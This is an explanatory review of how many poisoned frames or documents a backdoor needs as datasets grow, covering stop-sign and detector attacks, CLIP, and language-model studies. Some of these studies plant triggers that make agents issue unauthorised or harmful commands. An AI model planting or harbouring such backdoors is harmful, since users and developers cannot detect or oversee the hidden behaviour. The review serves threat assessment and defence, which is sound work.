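# How many poisoned frames a backdoor needs in large driving datasets

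## Backdoors, poison counts and poison shares

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data and shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a pattern, an object or an event. Otherwise, the model works as its makers intended. Backdoors are a concern for driving systems because these systems learn to recognise roads, signs and people from recorded images. Developers draw many of those images from fleet datasets, which are recorded by large numbers of customer or test vehicles and can contain billions of frames. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might need to corrupt a certain fraction of the frames, or a fixed number regardless of the dataset's size.

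### A sticker on a stop sign

The classic driving example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made versions of some stop-sign images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and labelled these as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and each of these images is a poisoned frame, meaning a training image that pairs the trigger with the label or outcome the attacker wants the model to learn.

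Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce the error between its predictions and the images' labels. The red octagon is enough to predict the label of an ordinary stop sign. On the poisoned frames, that prediction never matches the label, and the yellow square distinguishes these frames from ordinary stop signs. The easiest way to get both groups right is to keep the octagon rule and learn an exception for the square. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their networks, where some neurons in the last image-processing layer responded only when the trigger was in view.

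The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified that sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but in it the trigger worked as a physical object rather than a digital edit, without any further training.

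Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because developers test on images held back from training, and those images don't contain the trigger. On clean images the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a developer would need a matching network without the backdoor to notice these changes, and normally there isn't one. Poison meant to degrade a model across the board is easier to catch because it usually shows up in standard performance metrics, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

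### Counting poison and measuring success

Let N be the number of examples in the training set. The poison count, m, is the number of poisoned examples among them, and the poison share is m/N. Papers usually call the share the poisoning rate or the poisoning ratio.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. For a classifier, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

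Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

Here f is the trained model, T adds the trigger to an image x, y is the true class, and y_target is the class the attacker wants. The condition after the bar leaves out images that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula without that condition. By that formula, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% if there were ten equally common classes.

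Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate (ASR) and keeps clean accuracy close to that of a model trained without poisoned data.

Examples are hard to count in driving data. One frame may hold dozens of object instances, each a labelled car, sign or pedestrian, so a single poisoned frame can contain one poisoned object or twenty. Frames also come in clips, which are continuous stretches of video in which neighbouring frames look nearly alike. And a model often passes over its training set several times. Each use of a poisoned example in a training step is one exposure, so 250 poisoned frames give 2,500 exposures over ten passes.

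Some clean frames also work against the attacker. Suppose the fleet films stop signs with harmless yellow stickers, and the labels correctly read "stop". These contradicting frames push the model towards ignoring the sticker.

### False labels and labels that look correct

In the stop-sign example the attacker falsified the label. Researchers call this dirty-label poison, and its weakness is that anyone who looks at the frame can see the mistake. To test how much such poison stands out, Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a set of 50,000. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 worst fits, where a random sample of 300 would be expected to contain fewer than one. The other 80 or so were not among the images they inspected.

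Clean-label poison carries labels that look right to a human. The simplest version adds the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class, and it mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got an attack success rate above 50% for only one class. If a speed-limit sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the model can classify it from the sign alone and need not learn anything about the square. The clean-label backdoors worked once Turner and colleagues altered the images to make the ordinary content harder to recognise, so that the model relied on the trigger instead.

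According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, who often cannot control the labels. That assumption seems right for driving, because a person who tampers with what a car's camera sees does not gain control of the label, which the developer's annotators or software add later. A poison count from an experiment with false labels is therefore probably too low for such an attacker, unless the annotators or software make the labelling mistake the attacker needs.

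### What changes with an object detector

An image classifier gives one label per picture. Driving systems need object detectors, which return a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every object they find. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

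Clean accuracy for a detector is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector finds. Plotting precision against recall as the confidence cut-off varies gives a curve for each class, and mAP is the average area under these curves.

An attacker can also cause more kinds of error in a detector. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers that create a false object, such as a person on a motorway, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Other triggers change the class of the object beside them or of every object in the image. A trigger can also make the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian ahead.

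Each attack goal needs its own definition of attack success rate (ASR). For a false object, Chan and colleagues divide the number of confident, well-placed false boxes by the number of triggers. For a vanished object, they divide the number of disappearances by the number of target objects in the clean test images. They count a disappearance whenever the detector's confidence drops from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

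These scores can overstate an attack's success. A detector may put two boxes on the same object, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested the changed-class attack from *BadDet* on a common detector and measured an ASR of 99.45%, yet the detector still reported the true class for about 76% of the triggered objects. ASR doesn't measure how a car would respond to a sign labeled both "stop" and "speed limit", which depends on the software that processes the detector's output.

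### Fixed share or fixed count

Let m* be the smallest poison count that achieves a chosen ASR, say 90%, while clean accuracy holds up. Suppose that it grows with the dataset as a power of N:

m* = c × N^g

This notation is for comparing results and does not come from the literature. The constant c covers everything other than dataset size that affects the difficulty of the attack, including the trigger, the model, the labels and the attacker's goal. The exponent g describes how the amount of poison needed changes as the dataset grows.

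If g = 1, the count needed rises in proportion to the dataset. That is the fixed-share rule. If g = 0, the count stays the same at any size, which is the fixed-count rule. Values in between are possible, and g need not stay constant over the whole range from thousands of frames to billions. Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate, provided that everything except dataset size stays the same:

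g = log(m₂*/m₁*) / log(N₂/N₁)

If the number of poisoned frames needed doubles when a dataset grows a hundredfold, g is about 0.15. The share needed is m*/N = c × N^(g−1), so it shrinks as the dataset grows for any g below 1.

The table gives the poisoned frames needed under three assumptions. The middle column starts from 250 frames in a dataset of 100,000.

| Training frames (N) | Fixed share of 0.1% (g = 1) | In between (g = 0.5) | Fixed count of 250 (g = 0) |
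|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 250 |

At 100,000 frames, the choice of rule makes little difference. At a billion, the attacker needs a million poisoned frames under the fixed-share rule but only 250, or one in four million, under the fixed-count rule. Even with g = 0.5, the attacker would need to poison only one frame in 40,000. Collecting more clean data protects the developer under the fixed-share rule, because the attacker must then poison more frames. Under the fixed-count rule, it gives no such protection and makes the poisoned frames harder to find.

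All of this assumes an attacker who can place frames in the training data. NIST calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, although it lists documented cases against an early chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-classification service.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one case. Since larger models train on more data, that assumption implies that the practical risk falls as models grow. Public statements have often left it unclear whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of samples. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, has said that an attacker needs to control only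 "a few dozen training samples", a tiny fraction of the data. That gives both a count and a share, but leaves open which would stay the same if the dataset were a thousand times larger.

### Why papers report shares

Researchers report poison shares mostly for convenience. They tend to work on a few public benchmarks of fixed size, and a percentage is a simple way to describe how much of one they have altered. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used five shares from 0.1% to 10% on four datasets of 39,209 to 100,000 training images. A share of 0.1% is about 39 images in the smallest dataset and 100 in the largest.

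Within a single dataset this does no harm, but it can't distinguish the two rules, because doubling the share also doubles the count when N is fixed. Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, ASR mostly rises with the poison share, as expected under either rule. Comparing their datasets doesn't show which rule holds either, because they differ in image size and number of classes as well as in length.

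The poisoned share also depends on whether it is measured against one class or the whole dataset. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) note in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that an attacker who poisons 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes has poisoned about 0.01% of the whole dataset.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the same poison share has the same effect at different dataset sizes. They held the share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the poison count rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of a clean-label backdoor rose from about 6% to 92%, with nearly all of the rise coming after the count passed 200. The success rate of a different kind of poisoning, which uses no trigger and targets one chosen image, fell from 100% to 26%. If the share alone determined success, both rates should have stayed roughly level.

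The clean-label experiment shows that a poison percentage from one dataset can't be applied to another, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor needs a fixed count. The count grew with the dataset, and a network trained from scratch on 500 images is poor to begin with. In a second set-up, where the researchers retrained only the last part of a network that had already learned from other images, the same backdoor never got above 5% at any dataset size. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the percentage, the field's standard measure of an attacker's budget, is not a useful basis for comparison.

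Distinguishing the two rules requires an experiment that varies the amount of clean data while keeping the poison count fixed. Souly and colleagues ran one on language models, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tried.

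## Language models: how many poisoned documents were needed

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues published the largest test of the two rules up to that time. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford. They trained 72 language models from scratch.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the adjustable weights inside a network. Each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Since the larger models also had larger datasets, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the eight combinations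 of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in turn, scattered at random, and ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is crude, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly garbled.

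The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the largest model had also needed a 0.0035% share, as the fixed-share rule implies, the attack would have taken about 5,400 documents.

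The timing supports the same conclusion. A model processes the poisoned documents gradually during training, so the researchers could see how many it had processed when it began producing gibberish. In Anthropic's published curves, this happened after roughly 100 to 125 documents for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. For the 600-million-parameter model, it took 150 to 250, whether the dataset was half, equal to or double the usual size. That model also had the weakest final backdoor with 250 documents, with a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the different model sizes were hard to tell apart.

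The experiment by Souly and colleagues rules out the fixed-share rule over the range of dataset sizes tested, but the number of poisoned documents needed could still grow slowly with dataset size. They tried only three doses, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. If it was just above 100 for the smallest dataset, 6 billion tokens, and just under 250 for the largest, the exponent g would be log(2.5)/log(43), or about 0.24. A dataset a thousand times larger would then need about five times as much poison.

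Model size is a bigger complication. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution by clean data. Only the runs on half-size and double-size datasets test dilution with the model held fixed, and those datasets span a factor of four. A carmaker's situation may be closer to those runs than to the main comparison, because fleet data can keep growing while the computer in the car limits the size of the model.

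### Resuming a half-trained model

For follow-up tests that needed less compute, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They took the copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through training and continued training it with poisoned text. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

The poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Runs with different shares reached similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned samples. Runs with lower shares took longer to reach that number because they also trained on more clean text.

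Training proceeds in batches, and the model's weights change once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that learning it takes a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, so extra samples within one update are partly wasted. In a separate test, they trained copies of Pythia saved early, midway and almost at the end of training on entirely poisoned batches. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, regardless of how much clean text came before. But four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, many more than 250. A poison count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the samples were spread over training.

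Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, the researchers trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate fell in every case, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison, but three arrangements were too few to show a pattern. In another run, with five poisoned batches out of 143,000, the backdoor still worked some of the time after the remaining clean training.

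### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to shape how a model behaves. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They added poisoned examples to datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in data made little difference.

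When the language-switching test was repeated on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

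The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, later fine-tuning on clean data eventually removed the Llama backdoor almost completely. When they came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, although 20 could work when they came first. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference.

Most of the clean data added in the Llama test consisted of harmless instructions, which diluted the poison but did not contradict it. The results are therefore weak evidence about driving data that contains frames contradicting the poison.

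### The fitted curves

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues fitted equations to three of these experiments with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a simple formula matching the data. With m for the poison count and N for the dataset size, the formulas are:

- Llama fine-tuning: ASR = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^m)
- GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning: ASR = (2/N)^(0.9^m)
- Pythia pretraining: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^m)

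The Pythia formula has no N in it, so the success rate depends on the poison alone. For the other two, rearranging gives the poison needed for a chosen success rate. In the GPT-3.5-turbo case:

m = log[ log(N/2) / log(1/ASR) ] / log(1/0.9)

The count grows extremely slowly with the dataset size N, roughly as log log N. For an 80% success rate, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the count by about 17%, equivalent to a g of about 0.03. If the formula held up to a billion examples, the count would be only 35% higher than at 1,000.

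There is no good reason to trust it that far. Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions fit over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce another equation. The printed constants are also too coarse to predict actual counts. For a dataset of 1,000, they put the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples, while the experiment found 50 to 90, presumably because of rounding. The fits usefully describe how weak the dependence on N was between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

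### Harder behaviours took far more poison

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that using 250 documents to make models produce gibberish does not prove that the same number could make a frontier model leak data.

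A small test by Souly and colleagues suggested that later training might weaken a backdoor. They fine-tuned their backdoored models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Training on 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But this training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know.

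In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and a more realistic pipeline. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command, which is a generous measure.

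Even so, 250 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the rate was at most 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model became reliably dangerous only at a poisoned share of 0.1%, or roughly half a million documents, and then only with one of two triggers. The success rate averaged 92.7% with a trigger that could occur in ordinary use and 10.5% with a rare string. On a single attempt, those averages were 50.9% and 1.8%.

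At that dose, the backdoor with the ordinary trigger survived clean post-training, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. So general-purpose post-training can leave a backdoor intact, even though training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened one.

These runs show that 250 is not a universal number, but they are too noisy to show how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with dataset size. The same 50,000 documents were much less effective in the largest model, trained on 100 billion tokens, than in the middle one, trained on 40 billion, which would fit a backdoor that needs a fixed share of the data. But they were least effective in the smallest model, which was trained on only 15 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues trained one model per setting at these lower doses, and where they did repeat runs, the results varied widely. Three runs of the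 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

### The SilentCall dose experiment

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to issue an unauthorised command to other software when a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

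No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the random seed often decided the outcome. Four runs that each used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

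Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the data does not. Their evidence for a minimum number is strong, but they slightly overstate the claim about share. They report no steady trend when runs are grouped by share, yet the proportion of successful runs rises from 0 of 18 at the lowest shares to 4 of 4 at the highest, with one dip in the middle. Since the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, runs with a high share usually also had a high number of poisoned documents. The number of training steps also changed with the amount of clean data. The experiment supports a threshold near 1,000 poisoned documents for this behaviour, but it tests whether the threshold stays constant over a much narrower range of dataset sizes than Souly and colleagues used.

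The table sets the thresholds side by side.

| Experiment | Training stage | Planted behaviour | Clean data | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples for 80% ASR |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | Unauthorised software command | 795 to 3,181 examples | At least 750, commonly 1,000 or more, for 90% ASR |
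| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Harmful computer command | 100 billion tokens, 4-billion-parameter model | About 500,000 documents for 93% with one trigger; not reached with the other |

The number of poisoned documents needed can be nearly constant within a row but differ by a factor of several thousand between rows. In the notation m* = c × N^g, g may be close to zero even when c is very large. The rows also differ in model, learning rate and definition of success, so the behaviour is not the only cause of the differences in count.

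Two other fine-tuning studies show how much the set-up matters. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 10 poisoned examples each, which made up 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 57.7% when the planted text appeared several times in each poisoned answer and 26.0% when it appeared once. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as its trigger and reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples, close to the GPT-3.5-turbo figure.

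### When clean data helps the attacker

The SilentCall runs had a second threshold, for keeping the backdoor hidden. This one did depend on the balance between poisoned and clean data, because models learned from the clean examples when to leave the behaviour out. Of the installed backdoors, 31 of 36 fired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. With just 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored model misbehaved on 94% of ordinary prompts, which any routine test would catch.

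Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect, in which a fixed set of poison did nothing until they added clean data. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poison alone did not make it answer in German.

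This is probably because the clean lists showed the model that the trait went with the name, not the task. Clean data had to resemble the poison to have this effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers returned to zero. The backdoor still needed a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples in Qwen3-8B and a few thousand in the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it.

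The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers poisoned 500 images with a white patch and a false label. The patch fooled the network on 9.8% of digits from classes they had not poisoned, and on 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the poisoned classes. On the poisoned classes, the backdoor worked almost every time with or without the extra images, so the basic attack did not require clean data.

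Diluting the poisoned examples evidently weakens some backdoors and not others. The German backdoor weakened once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The 250 documents in the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues were far below that point, at about one per billion tokens, but they still worked. Two hundred and fifty frames among a billion would also be far below it.

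Clarke and colleagues also list earlier cases in which clean data protected the model. Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor through preference data (human judgements of which answer is better, used to train chatbots), and failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of it. In another study, where traits passed between models as in the number lists, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased source almost stopped the transfer. The fixed-count pattern has held for ordinary pretraining and for fine-tuning on example answers, but not for every way of training a language model.

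### Models that take both images and text

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them, are closer to driving systems. Recent results mostly give the poisoned share of the training data rather than a count. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three attacks on LLaVA-7B, an open model, and all three failed completely at 0.1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had worked poorly at 1% on a related model all worked well at about 5%.

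These figures look like support for a fixed share, but each comes from a single dataset, so they can't separate the two rules.

Reported counts vary enormously. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) raised the attack's success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with up to 10 poisoned samples on SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions. The same increase took up to 1,532 samples on FashionIQ, a set for finding clothes from pictures and descriptions. These are the largest numbers of samples tried, and smaller numbers may have been nearly as effective. The tasks also differ in much more than dataset size, so the gap can't be attributed to dilution.

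Beyond a certain number of poisoned samples, adding more may not make an attack more successful. In *Phantasia* (2026), increasing the number from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the success rate only from 73.07% to 73.27% on answering questions about images, and from 20.42% to 20.51% on writing captions. Both rates had levelled off by 1,000 samples, although the rate for captions was much lower, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that the attacker used too few poisoned samples.

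## Image classifiers and image-text models: how many poisoned images were needed

Carlini and Terzis, two researchers at Google, ran a similar test on images four years before Souly and colleagues published their language-model results. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), they kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the amount of clean data. The experiment is small by current standards, but no later image study seems to have replaced it.

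### A size test with up to three million images

Carlini and Terzis trained versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from pictures and their captions instead of class labels. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest description.

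The training data came from Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. The trigger was a small checkerboard patch, and the poisoned images paired it with captions about the attacker's chosen class. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%.

That estimate was expensive. The researchers trained 32 models for each of three poison counts, which took roughly 10,000 hours of GPU time. For their other tests they used a steadier measure that needed only eight models per data point, the backdoor z-score:

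z = (average similarity of triggered pairs − average similarity of ordinary pairs) / standard deviation for ordinary pairs

Similarity here compares the embeddings of two images and is close to 1 when they are nearly the same. Two random images scored around 0.1. With the patch on both images and 0.01% of the training data poisoned, they scored 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation.)

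The z-score doesn't take the attacker's chosen class into account. A high value shows only that the model treats patched images as similar, although Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two images getting the same label rises steeply with their similarity. A z-score of about five corresponded to an ASR of only about 50%, so a high score doesn't mean that the backdoor nearly always works.

Training on more than 3 million images would have cost too much, so the researchers tested smaller datasets. With 300 poisoned images, the z-score stayed almost constant from 50,000 to 3 million images, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the z-score was just as high up to 1 million images but dropped at 2 million and 3 million. In another test on the full 3 million images, 75 poisoned images gave a z-score of about 2.5.

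In this test, the fixed-count rule held when the number of poisoned images was well above the minimum but failed when it was close to it. Diluting 300 poisoned images sixtyfold made no visible difference to the backdoor, while doubling the dataset was enough to weaken a backdoor that used 75.

Carlini and Terzis conclude that scaling up the dataset does not prevent the attack. That is true of 300 poisoned images at the dataset sizes they tried, but their results don't exclude the fixed-share rule. If the backdoor needed 0.005% of the data, it would take 50 poisoned images in a dataset of 1 million, 100 in 2 million and 150 in 3 million, which fits every result for both counts. The same share of a 50,000-image dataset would be only two or three images, and they did not test so few. Classifiers trained on 50,000 images have usually needed tens or hundreds of poisoned images with a plain patch,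 so two or three is hard to believe. The minimum count therefore probably grows more slowly than the dataset, but this experiment can't show by how much.

The spacing of the poisoned images may also matter. With batches of 1,024 images, 300 poisoned images in 3 million appear about once every ten batches. The backdoor still worked at that density, whereas the German-language backdoor that Clarke and colleagues tested weakened below one poisoned example per batch. Seventy-five poisoned images were still enough at about one every 13 batches, but too few at one every 26.

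Carlini and Terzis also tried an attack without a trigger, which makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. Three poisoned images among the 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. In a different set of 15 million images, 15 poisoned images succeeded 20% of the time. The attack did worse with the same share of poisoned images and five times the count, which fits neither rule. Each rate comes from 32 models, so chance could explain much of the gap, and the two datasets also have different captions.

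### Patch placement, patch size and model size

The minimum number of poisoned images depended on where the patch was placed. With 75 poisoned images in 3 million, placing the patch in the same corner every time gave the z-score of 2.5, while random placement gave almost zero. Above about 300 poisoned images, random placement became much more effective than fixed placement, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image. A model can apparently learn to respond to a patch in a fixed corner from fewer examples than it needs to respond to the patch anywhere in an image.

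Random placement is closer to driving, where a real object's position, apparent size and angle all change as the car moves. Poisoned-image counts from experiments with a patch in a fixed corner are therefore probably too low for a trigger on the road.

Patch size had less effect once the patch was large enough to work. On images 224 pixels wide, the attack failed with a patch of 2 by 2 pixels and began to work at 4 by 4. The z-score kept rising up to 16 by 16 pixels, which is still less than 1% of the image. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and the score may have fallen at 32 by 32.

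Larger models were easier to backdoor. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, results varied between runs, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4. With 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Larger language models were also easier to backdoor. A developer who moves to a larger model may therefore make an attack easier without changing the data.

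### Four attacks at a constant 1% share

The dataset-size test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which kept the poisoned share at 1%, covered the hidden-trigger backdoor and feature collision as well as two attacks already described, the clean-label backdoor and the single-image attack convex polytope. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses training images that look ordinary, and the patch appears only when the attacker activates the backdoor. Feature collision has no trigger and alters training images so that the network represents them almost exactly as it represents the one picture the attacker wants misclassified. Convex polytope surrounds that picture with poisoned images in the network's internal representation.

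| Attack | Trigger? | 5 poisoned in 500 | 100 in 10,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 6% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 26% | 55% | 53% |
| Feature collision | No | 46% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | No | 100% | 82% | 26% |

Unlike the clean-label backdoor, the hidden-trigger backdoor improved early and then levelled off. Its success rate stayed between 53% and 62% as the number of poisoned images rose from 100 to 500. This plateau is consistent with a fixed share, but also with an attack that had already reached its maximum success rate.

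The attacks also used different set-ups. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on the same kind of images, while for the clean-label backdoor they trained the whole network from scratch. When they tested all four attacks in the same set-up, the hidden-trigger backdoor did not exceed 10% at any size.

Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images in a 2,500-image dataset from 50 to 250, or from 2% to 10%, but the backdoors remained weak. Against a network the attacker knew, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate rose from 7% to 10%, while the clean-label backdoor's fell from 5% to 1%. When attacks are this weak, a test of dataset size can't distinguish between the two rules.

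### Small counts in CIFAR-10

Most of the low counts in the image literature come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original patch attack on CIFAR-10 with false labels, about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a very effective backdoor.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took finer measurements in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, comparing randomly chosen images with images that an algorithm had picked as especially useful to the attacker. The table shows ASR for three kinds of trigger. The blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, and the clean-label trigger is a faint wave pattern on correctly labelled images.

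| Poisoned images in 50,000 | Patch, random | Patch, picked | Blended, random | Blended, picked | Clean-label, random | Clean-label, picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| 54 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| 108 | 62.6% | 76.4% | 50.7% | 64.6% | 12.0% | 32.7% |
| 216 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 75.7% | 87.2% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| 432 | 89.2% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 36.5% | 65.8% |

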